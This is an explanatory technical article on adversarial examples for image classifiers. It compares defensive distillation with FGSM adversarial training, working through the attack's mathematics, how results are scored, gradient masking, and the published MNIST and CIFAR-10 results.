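# Defensive distillation and FGSM adversarial training compared: clean accuracy and robustness

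## The attack, the two defences and how they are scored

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, altered very slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is one of the oldest and fastest ways to make one. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced FGSM and proposed training the classifier on FGSM examples as well as ordinary images as a defence. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed another defence, defensive distillation, in which a network learns from the softened outputs of a first network of the same design.

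Researchers have since tested both defences against FGSM, and their results appear to conflict. Distillation almost eliminates the attack's success in some experiments, but in others a distilled network does no better than an undefended one. Interpreting these results requires some knowledge of how the attack uses a network's gradient and what the various success rates measure.

### From an image to a loss

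To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers: one per pixel in greyscale, three per pixel in colour. The network turns that list into one score per class. These scores are the logits, $z_1, \ldots, z_N$, and a last step, the softmax, converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. For three classes with logits 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 at $T = 1$, and 0.367, 0.332 and 0.301 at $T = 20$. As $T$ grows, all of them approach $1/N$. The order of the classes stays the same, so temperature changes the network's confidence but not its predicted class. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) used high temperatures to bring out the information in the small probabilities. In its example, a good network is unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW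 for a garbage truck, but far less likely still to mistake it for a carrot.

Training usually measures error with the cross-entropy loss, which is $J = -\log q_y$ for an image with true class $y$. In the example above (at $T = 1$), the loss is 0.14 if the first class is correct and 4.14 if the third is. When the label is a set of probabilities $p$, as in distillation, the loss becomes $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$.

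The derivative of this loss with respect to each logit is simple: $(q_i - p_i)/T$, as Hinton and colleagues show. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for tracing derivatives backwards through a network, carries it on to the weights during training. An attacker holds the weights fixed and carries it all the way to the pixels instead:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_k} = \sum_i \frac{q_i - p_i}{T}\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_k}$$

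The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written $\nabla_x J$, contains one number for each input value. Each number is the rate at which the loss rises as that input value increases.

### The single step of FGSM

The attacker wants the highest loss available without changing any input value by more than epsilon. Call the change $\eta$ and the gradient $g$. For small changes the loss is roughly a straight line:

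$$J(x+\eta) \approx J(x) + \sum_k \eta_k g_k$$

Each term in the sum involves one input value only, so the attacker can settle them one at a time. Where $g_k$ is positive, the best choice is $\eta_k = +\epsilon$; where it is negative, $-\epsilon$. The loss then rises by $\epsilon \sum_k |g_k|$, and on the straight-line approximation no permitted change does better. That gives the method:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

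In practice the attacker also clips the result to legal pixel values. The attack takes one pass of backpropagation. It uses the gradient's sign and ignores its size, so an input value with a gradient of a billionth moves as far as one with a gradient of ten, and only values with a gradient of exactly zero stay the same.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a dot product to explain why such small changes do so much damage. Suppose a score is $w \cdot x$, a weighted sum of $n$ inputs whose weights have average size $m$. Setting $\eta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(w)$ makes every input push the score the same way, and the score grows by $\epsilon m n$. Epsilon limits the change to each input, but the total effect grows with the number of inputs. A handwritten-digit image from the MNIST dataset has 784 pixels, so with an average weight size of 0.1 and an epsilon of 0.25, the score moves by 0.25 ×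 0.1 × 784 = 19.6. In a softmax at $T = 1$, that can multiply the odds between two classes by more than 300 million. Random noise of the same size per pixel mostly cancels out. If every weight has size 0.1, adding or subtracting 0.25 at random typically shifts the score by about 0.7.

The straight-line argument is exact for logistic regression, which passes a single weighted sum through a squashing function. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on FGSM images with an epsilon of 0.25. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable to the same attack because designers build them to behave almost linearly, which makes them easier to train. For a deep network, though, the straight line is only an approximation, and FGSM can miss changes within the epsilon limit that would cause an error.

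### Four datasets and several meanings of epsilon

Most of the experiments use four collections of labelled images.

| Dataset | Contents | Classes | Input values per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Greyscale handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels | 10 | 784 |
| SVHN | Colour crops of house numbers from street photographs, 32 × 32 | 10 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 32 × 32 | 10 | 3,072 |
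| ImageNet | Large colour photographs of many kinds of object | 1,000 | Often over 150,000 |

A value of epsilon can be interpreted only if the pixel scale is known. Image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255, and *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives epsilon in those units. Most other papers divide by 255 and use a 0–1 scale, where a common setting for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031. Networks often take inputs in another form. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) lists several, including the ranges −0.5 to 0.5 and −1 to 1, and values standardised by subtracting the dataset's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

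When pixel values are rescaled, epsilon must be rescaled by the same factor. An epsilon of 8/255 on the 0–1 scale becomes 0.063 on the −1 to 1 scale, and 0.125 after standardising a channel with a standard deviation of 0.25. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026) makes this last conversion explicitly so that the limit on the raw image stays the same. Epsilons in older papers can be misread if the scale is overlooked. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 with an epsilon of 0.1, but on preprocessed images with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so their 0.1 is a fifth of a standard deviation rather than a tenth of the brightness range. Their well-known ImageNet picture uses 0.007, which is the smallest step of an 8-bit image after the network's own conversion and corresponds to 0.004 on the 0–1 scale.

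Even on the same scale, how demanding a given epsilon is depends on the dataset. A typical MNIST setting is 0.3, nearly ten times the usual 8/255 on CIFAR-10. MNIST images can tolerate more noise because their pixels are close to either black or white. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that people can often still read an MNIST digit under noise of 0.3, while noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. Datasets also differ in their number of inputs and classes. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini compares ranking defences across datasets to choosing a simple network over a ResNet, a much stronger design, because the simple network scored 99% on MNIST and the ResNet scored 95% on CIFAR.

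### What the attacker knows, wants and scores

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the defended model's parameters and gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a different model, and these often fool the defended model too. White-box access includes everything a transfer attacker has, so a well-made white-box attack should never do worse than a transfer attack.

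An untargeted attack, such as the FGSM formula above, succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class $t$, and its one-step version moves the input in a direction that lowers the loss for that class: $x' = x - \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, t))$. Carlini and Wagner (2016) call this version "fast gradient sign" in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, so two papers can both report FGSM results for different attacks. Targeted attacks are harder, and on ImageNet they are also more informative, because an untargeted attack can succeed by making the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another, an example from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*.

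Three scores appear throughout the literature. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack and epsilon. Attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack achieves its goal, but papers use different denominators. For untargeted attacks, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) divides by the images the model originally classified correctly; for targeted attacks, it divides by all test images.

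Suppose a model classifies 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly, and an untargeted attack makes it misclassify 4,500 of those, while the 1,000 it already got wrong stay wrong. Robust accuracy is 45%. By the convention of Dong and colleagues, the attack success rate is 50%, because it counts only the 9,000 images the model originally got right, so the two figures don't add up to 100%. If the attack was instead targeted, and only 2,000 of the 5,500 wrong answers were the class the attacker wanted, the success rate over all 10,000 images is 20%, but robust accuracy is still 45%. A low targeted success rate is therefore weak evidence of high robust accuracy.

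### PGD and gradient masking

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repairs the main weakness of FGSM by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^t, y))\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any input value that differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$ back to the limit. The attacker usually starts from a random point inside the limit. PGD with a single step of size $\epsilon$ from the original image is FGSM. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD 100,000 times around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that no attack relying on gradients alone was likely to do much better. PGD remains the standard benchmark attack, according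 to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). Carlini and colleagues, who include one of FGSM's inventors, hold that FGSM was never a serious test of security.

Measured robustness can depend mostly on the choice of attack. Dong and colleagues tested an undefended ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 92.6% on clean images, 72.9% on FGSM examples transferred from an adversarially trained network, 21.6% under white-box FGSM, and 0% under the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start.

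All these attacks rely on the model's gradients to find images that it misclassifies. In gradient masking, the gradients no longer help an attacker, but the model still misclassifies some nearby images. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) gives the example of a saturated softmax, which is so confident that the computer rounds the loss and its gradient to zero. A zero gradient gives the attacker no direction to follow, so the attack fails and the defence looks stronger than it is.

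In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) list symptoms of obfuscated gradients, which are useless to an attacker. One-step attacks beat iterative ones, or attacks without access to the model's gradients beat white-box ones. Random sampling finds adversarial images that gradient-based attacks missed. Raising epsilon doesn't raise the success rate. Of the nine defences they examined from one 2018 conference, seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their adapted attacks defeated six of those completely and one in part.

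### The two defences in brief

In defensive distillation, the defender trains a network at a high temperature $T$ and records its probabilities for every training image. The defender then trains a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, and runs it at $T = 1$. Papernot and colleagues hoped the softer labels would make the second network's outputs change more gradually around each image, leaving an attacker smaller gradients to exploit.

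FGSM adversarial training changes the training images but not their labels. At each training step, the defender attacks the current model with FGSM and trains it to classify the resulting images correctly, usually alongside clean images. Mądry and colleagues describe adversarial training in general as a contest in which the attacker picks the change that maximises the loss and the defender picks the weights that minimise it. FGSM training approximates the attacker's best change with a single step, calculated as if the loss were linear.

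### Reading accuracy against epsilon

A single robust accuracy is one point on a curve of accuracy against epsilon. The curve starts at clean accuracy, where epsilon is zero, and should fall as epsilon grows. By an epsilon of 0.5 on the 0–1 scale, accuracy can't stay above random guessing because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, an attacker can then turn any image into the same flat grey. A curve that levels off well above chance at large epsilon is a sign that the attack has failed.

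Under a weak attack, measured accuracy can rise as epsilon increases. Kurakin and colleagues attacked an undefended ImageNet network with the targeted one-step method, aiming at the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. Accuracy fell from 78.4% on clean images to 30.8% at an epsilon of 2 (out of 255) and 27.2% at 4 and 8, then rose to 29.5% at 16. The longer step produced less harmful changes, but the network can't be more robust at 16 than at 8, since every image within 8 levels of the original is also within 16.

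The accuracy curves of two defences can also cross as epsilon increases. Dong and colleagues compared PGD training on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a related method that trades some clean accuracy for robustness. PGD training was more accurate on clean images (87.3% against 84.9%). Under white-box attack, TRADES was more accurate at an epsilon of 0.05, but PGD training was ahead again by 0.15. Which method appears more robust therefore depends on the epsilon tested.

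## Training on FGSM examples: the 2014 MNIST experiment

Training on adversarial examples is slightly older than FGSM. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues used L-BFGS, an optimisation routine, to search for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong class. They mixed a pool of these examples into the MNIST training set and kept replacing part of the pool with new ones. Their small network misclassified under 1.2% of clean test images, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size trained with weight decay alone (a penalty on large weights) and about 1.3% for one trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. But every example needed its own optimisation run, which made large experiments impractical. FGSM needs only one gradient per image, so Goodfellow and colleagues could attack the network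 at every training step.

### The mixed objective

Their training loss averages the loss on each image and the loss on its FGSM version:

$$\tilde{J}(\theta, x, y) = \alpha J(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, J\big(\theta,\; x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),\; y\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Goodfellow and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, giving clean and attacked images equal weight. This was their first guess, and it worked well enough that they didn't try other values. Making the attacked images takes an extra pass of backpropagation at each step, which roughly doubles training time, according to *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2015).

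The attacked images depend on the weights $\theta$, so they are out of date as soon as the weights change. For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM adds the same pattern to every image of one class and subtracts it from every image of the other. If the defender made the examples once and kept them, the classifier could learn to identify the label from the pattern. An attacker would then compute a new pattern from the new weights, and the classifier would have no defence against it. Remaking the examples from the current model updates the pattern as the weights change.

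Mądry and colleagues later used Danskin's theorem to give a more formal reason for attacking the current model rather than an old one. Under the theorem, the defender can compute how the worst-case loss changes with the weights by finding the worst-case input for the current weights, treating it as fixed, and taking the ordinary gradient there. This is still the justification for the practice, although the theorem's conditions don't strictly hold for neural networks and FGSM only approximates the worst case.

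Treating the attacked image as fixed also prevents training from accounting for how the attack will change with the weights, since the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues tried perturbations without this problem, such as small rotations, but these improved clean accuracy much less. They also tried perturbing the hidden layers, which Szegedy and colleagues had found essential, but perturbing the input usually worked better. When the hidden layers were perturbed, networks with unbounded hidden units made their activations very large, so a perturbation of fixed size no longer mattered.

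### Logistic regression, where FGSM is exact

The effect of FGSM training is easiest to see in logistic regression, the model used to classify 3s and 7s in the previous section. The two classes have labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and the model's probability for class +1 is $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The margin $s = y(w \cdot x + b)$ is positive when the model is correct and grows with the probability it assigns to the correct class. The loss is $\zeta(-s)$, where $\zeta(z) = \log(1 + e^z)$ is the softplus function. Softplus is close to zero when $z$ is very negative and close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive.

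The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is $-\sigma(-s)\,y\,w$. Since $\sigma(-s)$ is always positive, the sign of the gradient is $-y\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, and FGSM produces $x' = x - \epsilon\, y\, \mathrm{sign}(w)$. The new margin is

$$y(w \cdot x' + b) = s - \epsilon\, w \cdot \mathrm{sign}(w) = s - \epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$$

where $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Training on FGSM examples therefore means minimising

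$$\zeta\big(\epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 - y(w \cdot x + b)\big)$$

No permitted change lowers the margin further, because the score is exactly linear in the pixels. Feng and Paudice analyse this loss in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026). The version printed in 2014 puts $y$ in front of the whole bracket, which turns the penalty into a bonus for one of the two classes. In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018), Galloway, Tanay and Taylor traced the error to a label missing from the gradient.

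The attack lowers an image's margin by $\epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$, which is 19.6 with the weights and epsilon of the earlier MNIST example. A margin of 25 falls to 5.4, with a loss of 0.0045. The model classifies a clean image with a margin of 10 correctly and with near certainty, but the attack lowers that margin to −9.6 and raises the loss to 9.6.

### L1 weight decay and underfitting

L1 weight decay also penalises $\lVert w \rVert_1$, but outside the softplus:

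$$\zeta(-s) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

This penalty always pushes the weights toward zero with the same force, $\lambda$. Under FGSM training, the force from each image is $\epsilon\,\sigma(\epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 - s)$, which depends on the margin. In the example above, it is about 0.001 for the image with a margin of 25 and almost the full 0.25 for the image with a margin of 10. Images classified correctly by a large margin contribute almost nothing, so the total force can fade as the model improves.

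When a model fits the data poorly, the penalty stays at nearly full strength because most images fall short of the required margin. It therefore shrinks weights that the model also needs to classify clean images. Goodfellow and colleagues recognised that adversarial training would make such a model's underfitting worse.

Whether the penalty can disappear depends on the data. An image's margin divided by $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is the smallest per-pixel change that moves the image to the decision boundary, so the loss can approach zero only if a flat boundary separates the classes and is more than epsilon away from every training image. When such a boundary exists, Feng and Paudice prove that gradient descent with any constant step size moves slowly towards the direction with the largest margin under attack.

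On MNIST 3s and 7s, FGSM training at an epsilon of 0.25 doesn't appear to provide robustness without lowering clean accuracy. When Galloway and colleagues reran the experiment with FGSM training, the model always reached about 96% clean accuracy and 71% accuracy under FGSM, given enough steps. The undefended model from 2014 had only 1% accuracy under attack, but its clean error was 1.6%, compared with about 4% after FGSM training. The penalty from FGSM training didn't fade either. Confidence fell during training, the training loss rose, and few weights were left above zero. At an epsilon of 0.5, training failed altogether.

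Galloway and colleagues conclude that weight decay is a sounder defence than FGSM training, and their better evidence comes from attacks other than FGSM. Turning a small number of well-chosen pixels white reduced the FGSM-trained model's accuracy to chance, while an undefended model withstood the attack. Their results on FGSM alone don't support the conclusion. One of their models with L2 weight decay (which penalises the squares of the weights) got 59% of FGSM images wrong, compared with 29% for the FGSM-trained model, which had about the same clean error.

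Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) offer an explanation for why so few pixels matter in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. For a linear classifier, a pixel's benefit is roughly its correlation with the label, and its harm under attack is epsilon. A robust classifier should therefore ignore every pixel whose correlation is below epsilon, and theirs did when trained to tell 5s from 7s. It then relies only on the remaining pixels, which makes them an obvious target for an attacker who may change a few pixels by a lot.

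Deep networks have more freedom. Lyu and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, training on FGSM examples adds $\epsilon \lVert \nabla_x J \rVert_1$ to the ordinary loss. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the mixed objective becomes roughly

$$J + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} \lVert \nabla_x J \rVert_1$$

A deep network can reduce this term by flattening its output around each training image while still giving different images different answers. A linear model can't, because its score has the same slope everywhere. L1 weight decay doesn't account for this difference. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied it to the first layer of a deep MNIST network, a coefficient of 0.0025 kept training error above 5%, and smaller coefficients didn't help. FGSM training worked well at an epsilon of 0.25. Galloway and colleagues object, fairly, that this comparison rests on a single reported figure with few details of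 the set-up.

### Clean error on MNIST

The main experiment used dropout to train a maxout network, in which each hidden unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. The network received the pixels as a list, with no information about which were neighbours.

| Units per layer | FGSM training | Clean test error |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | No | 0.94% |
| 240 | Yes | 0.84% |
| 1,600 | No | 1.14% |
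| 1,600 | Yes | 0.782% (mean of five runs) |

For the larger network, Goodfellow and colleagues also changed their stopping rule. The usual rule stopped training once the error on held-out clean images had not improved for 100 passes through the data. With FGSM training, that error levelled off while the error on held-out FGSM images was still changing, so they used the FGSM error to choose the number of passes and then retrained on all 60,000 images. Four of the five runs had a clean error of 0.77% and one had 0.83%.

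The drop from 0.94% to 0.84% is only ten images out of 10,000, which is weak evidence by itself. The larger network gives stronger evidence. FGSM training lowered its error from 1.14% to 0.782%, or about 36 fewer mistakes, although the new stopping rule may account for some of them. Goodfellow and colleagues called 0.782% the best published result for this version of MNIST, but statistically indistinguishable from an earlier 0.79%.

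Clean accuracy rose because the attacked images acted as a regulariser, a constraint that stops a network from fitting chance patterns in its training set. The larger network could overfit, and without FGSM training it did worse than the small one. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training reduces test error when labelled examples are few and overfitting is the main problem. Consistent with this, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when they gave the network only a small part of MNIST, and that the benefit shrank as they added data.

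Later MNIST experiments found smaller gains or none. Lyu and colleagues used FGSM training to reduce the clean error of a convolutional maxout network from 0.45% to 0.41%, and found that an epsilon of 0.1 worked better than 0.25. Tsipras and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean and PGD examples. Clean accuracy rose from 99.31% to 99.43% at an epsilon of 0.1, but fell to 99.22% at 0.2 and 99.17% at 0.3. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports clean accuracy of 99.48% for an undefended network and 99.46% and 99.43% for two adversarially trained ones, and notes that accuracy on MNIST may already be too high to show a difference.

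The 2014 experiment therefore shows a gain only on MNIST, for a network that still had room to improve. The gain did not carry over to harder datasets, where adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. Lyu and colleagues did cut a small CIFAR-10 network's error from 12.93% to 12.28%, but they limited the perturbation's total Euclidean length instead of the change to each pixel.

### Error on FGSM examples

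The gain in robustness was much larger. At an epsilon of 0.25, FGSM caused the undefended maxout network to misclassify 89.4% of attacked test images. After FGSM training the figure was 17.9%, so robust accuracy rose from 10.6% to 82.1%. Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked each network with examples made on the other:

| Source of the FGSM examples | Error of the undefended network | Error of the FGSM-trained network |
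|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 89.4% | 19.6% |
| FGSM-trained network | 40.9% | 17.9% |

Training on random noise gave none of this protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one maxout network on images with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and another on images with each pixel changed by an amount drawn uniformly from −0.25 to 0.25. The networks misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM examples respectively, about the same as with no defence. Random changes mostly cancel out, so the noisy images were hardly more difficult to classify than clean ones. Averaging the outputs of twelve separately trained networks didn't help either, with an error rate of 91.1%.

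FGSM training also lowered the network's mean confidence on the FGSM examples it misclassified, from 97.6% without the defense to 81.4%. A system that rejected only low-confidence predictions would still accept many of these errors.

Examples made from the undefended network fooled the FGSM-trained network more often (19.6%) than examples made from the trained network's own gradients (17.9%). White-box FGSM therefore missed some errors within the epsilon limit. Some of the difference may come from label leaking, in which the perturbation gives away the correct answer. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined this classifier in 2016 and found 79 leaked labels among the 10,000 test images at an epsilon of 0.3. The network classified those images correctly when the attack used the true label, but misclassified them when it didn't. The effect was too small to notice in 2014 because far more images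 fooled the network than had leaked labels.

Goodfellow and colleagues measured the trained network's robustness only with single FGSM steps, not with an iterative attack such as L-BFGS, which two of them had used in an earlier paper. The 82.1% is therefore only an upper limit on the network's robust accuracy at an epsilon of 0.25. The true figure is unknown, but Mądry and colleagues later found that FGSM training at large epsilons gave their own networks no robustness to PGD.

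## Defensive distillation on MNIST and CIFAR-10

FGSM training prepares a network for one attack, while defensive distillation uses no adversarial examples and changes only the labels and the softmax temperature. Papernot and colleagues wanted a defence that kept the network's design, accuracy and running speed. They ruled out weight decay because they expected it to cause underfitting, and penalties on the network's derivatives because these make training harder.

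### The procedure

Hinton and colleagues used distillation for compression, training a small student network to reproduce a large teacher network's output probabilities. Defensive distillation uses a student no smaller than the teacher and has four steps.

1. The defender trains the teacher on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at a high temperature $T$, such as 20 or 100.
2. The defender runs the teacher on every training image, still at temperature $T$, and records its probabilities. These are the soft labels. The ordinary, or hard, label of a badly written 7 puts all the probability on 7, but its soft label might put 0.6 on 7 and 0.4 on 1.
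3. The defender trains the student on the same images at the same $T$, with the soft labels in place of the hard ones.
4. The defender sets the student's temperature to 1 and deploys it.

The defence costs an extra training run but adds nothing to the time the deployed network needs to classify an image.

On CIFAR-10, the network's largest probability averaged 0.72 at $T = 1$, 0.14 at $T = 20$ and 0.11 at $T = 40$, close to the 0.10 of a uniform distribution.

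### The argument from soft labels

With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, so training pushes the network towards certainty even when an image is ambiguous. With a soft label, the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so being more certain than the teacher raises the loss. Papernot and colleagues expected a student trained this way to fit individual training images less tightly and respond more consistently to nearby inputs. They supported this with an argument from learning theory, but acknowledged that it didn't prove a distilled network generalises better.

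They also acknowledged that if the loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher, perfect training would reproduce the teacher, and the second round of training would achieve nothing. They answered that real training never reaches that minimum. But their experiments compared the student with a network trained without distillation, rather than with the high-temperature teacher run at $T = 1$, so the results can't separate the effect of the soft labels from the effect of the temperature.

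### The argument from the Jacobian

Their other argument concerns the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output probability with respect to every input value. Differentiating the softmax at temperature $T$ gives

$$\frac{\partial q_i}{\partial x_k} = \frac{q_i}{T}\left(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_k} - \sum_l q_l \frac{\partial z_l}{\partial x_k}\right)$$

Papernot and colleagues concluded from the factor $1/T$ that a higher temperature shrinks every entry if the logits stay fixed. With smaller entries, a small change to the image changes the output less, so an attacker should have to change the image more.

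A high temperature makes the softmax output less sensitive to the logits, but the defender sets $T$ back to 1 before using the network. For the logits 4, 2 and 0 from the earlier softmax example, the probability of the top class increases with its logit at a rate of $q_1(1-q_1)/T$. This rate is 0.115 at $T = 1$ and 0.012 at $T = 20$, so the output is about ten times less sensitive at the higher temperature. If the logits stay the same when the temperature returns to 1, the rate returns to 0.115.

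Papernot and colleagues replied that changing the temperature doesn't change the weights. In their view, training at a high temperature encodes the lower sensitivity in the weights, where it remains after deployment. They called this an intuition and wrote that "further formal analysis is needed".

The assumption of fixed logits is also doubtful, because the network learns its logits at the high temperature. Carlini and Wagner point out that a softmax at temperature $T$ gives the same output as an ordinary softmax on logits divided by $T$, so a network trained at $T = 100$ can cancel the temperature by making its logits 100 times larger. They measured growth of roughly that size.

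Even with fixed logits, a higher temperature doesn't always reduce sensitivity. With logits of 40, 20 and 0, the network is almost certain of the top class at $T = 1$, and that class's probability changes with its logit at a rate of only about 0.000000002. At $T = 20$ the network is less certain and the rate is 0.011, several million times higher. The Jacobian argument is therefore a reason to test distillation, but it doesn't establish that the deployed network is smoother.

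### Clean accuracy

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence on two nine-layer networks, one for MNIST and a wider one for CIFAR-10. Both consisted mainly of convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. Each trained for 50 passes through the data, with dropout. On the 10,000 test images of each dataset, the results at $T = 20$ were:

| Dataset | Accuracy without distillation | Accuracy with distillation | Change in number of errors |
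|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.51% | 99.05% | 49 to 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.95% | 81.39% | 1,905 to 1,861 |

At all the temperatures Papernot et al. tried, from 1 to 100, distillation lowered accuracy by less than 1.28 percentage points on MNIST and by at most 1.37 on CIFAR-10. They called this impact acceptable in their 2016 conference talk.

The number of errors on MNIST nearly doubled, although the loss in percentage points was small. Carlini and Wagner (2016) rebuilt the MNIST experiment in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* and also found a small loss, from 99.4% to 99.1% at $T = 100$. Defensive distillation therefore does seem to reduce accuracy slightly on MNIST.

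The CIFAR-10 gain is less convincing because it amounts to 44 images, about what chance alone could produce in a test set of this size. Papernot and colleagues suggested that distillation helps a network generalise, and the CIFAR-10 network had more room to improve than the MNIST one. But the temperature alone might explain a gain. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, trained a much stronger CIFAR-10 network on hard labels, with no teacher, and tested it at $T = 1$. Raising the training temperature from 1 to 100 increased clean accuracy from 94.26% to 95.05%.

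### The saliency-map attack

In the original experiments, Papernot and colleagues used their own saliency-map attack rather than FGSM. This attack changes a few pixels by a large amount. The attacker computes the Jacobian, ranks the pixels by how much changing them would favour a chosen wrong class over the others, and sets the highest-ranked pixels to a fixed extreme value. The attacker repeats these steps until the network predicts the chosen class or 112 input values have changed, which is 14.3% of an MNIST image and 3.6% of a CIFAR-10 image.

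For each dataset, they took 100 test images and tried to make the network misclassify each one as each of the nine wrong classes, for a total of 900 targeted attacks per network. The success rates below are the percentages of those 900 attacks that succeeded.

| Distillation temperature | CIFAR-10 success rate | MNIST success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 87.89% | 95.89% |
| 1 | 92.78% | 91% |
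| 2 | 87.67% | 82.23% |
| 5 | 67% | 24.67% |
| 10 | 47.56% | 6.78% |
| 20 | 18.23% | 1.34% |
| 30 | 13.23% | 1.44% |
| 40 | 9.34% | 0.45% |
| 50 | 6.23% | 1.45% |
| 100 | 5.11% | 0.45% |

The small rises on MNIST above $T = 20$ amount to only a few attacks out of 900. A separate CIFAR-10 run at $T = 20$ gave 16.76% instead of 18.23%, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the overall fall is far too large to be noise. Papernot and colleagues suggested that the curve flattens once the soft labels are almost even, because raising the temperature further barely changes them.

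They also measured robustness as the average share of input values that the attack had to change. On MNIST this rose from 1.55% to 13.79% at $T = 20$, and on CIFAR-10 from 0.39% to 2.56% at $T = 50$. These figures measure the difficulty of one attack, and a better attack might find a misclassified image with fewer changes. The MNIST figure is also close to the 14.3% limit at which the attack stopped in the main experiment, so the stopping rule could have limited the average. When Carlini and Wagner later used a stronger attack to measure the distance to the nearest misclassified image, they found almost no correlation with temperature.

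Resistance to this attack is also weak evidence of resistance to FGSM, which changes every pixel by a small amount. Galloway and colleagues showed in experiments with logistic regression that a model can gain one kind of robustness while losing the other.

### Temperature or soft labels?

The row for $T = 1$ shows the effect of soft labels without a raised temperature. The attack still succeeded 91% of the time on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 it succeeded slightly more often than against the undistilled network. Soft labels alone therefore provided almost no protection, even though the CIFAR-10 probabilities at that temperature were far from certain.

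Papernot and colleagues also tried artificial soft labels on MNIST, with 0.9 for the correct class and the same small value for each of the others. The attack succeeded 86% of the time. They took this as evidence that the teacher's information about similarities between classes was essential. But one would also expect this result if defensive distillation worked mainly because of the high temperature, since they don't describe raising the temperature in this test.

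The experiment by Xuan and colleagues supports the second explanation. They trained a CIFAR-10 network without a teacher, and raising the training temperature from 1 to 100 increased its accuracy under untargeted PGD from 0% to 94.29%, at an epsilon of 8/255. Under an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's work, accuracy was only 37.32% at the same epsilon. Most of the images that withstood PGD could therefore still be changed, within that epsilon, into images the network misclassified. Xuan and colleagues also report that the network had no robustness to targeted attacks. Evidently, a high training temperature can make PGD fail even without a teacher, while leaving in place the errors PGD is supposed to find.

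### Gradients below $10^{-40}$

To test whether distillation made the network smoother, Papernot and colleagues measured the average size of the gradients available to an attacker for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They grouped the images by that average:

| Average gradient size | Images without distillation | Images with distillation at $T = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.001 | 4,763 | 172 |
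| Below $10^{-40}$ | 8 | 7,908 |

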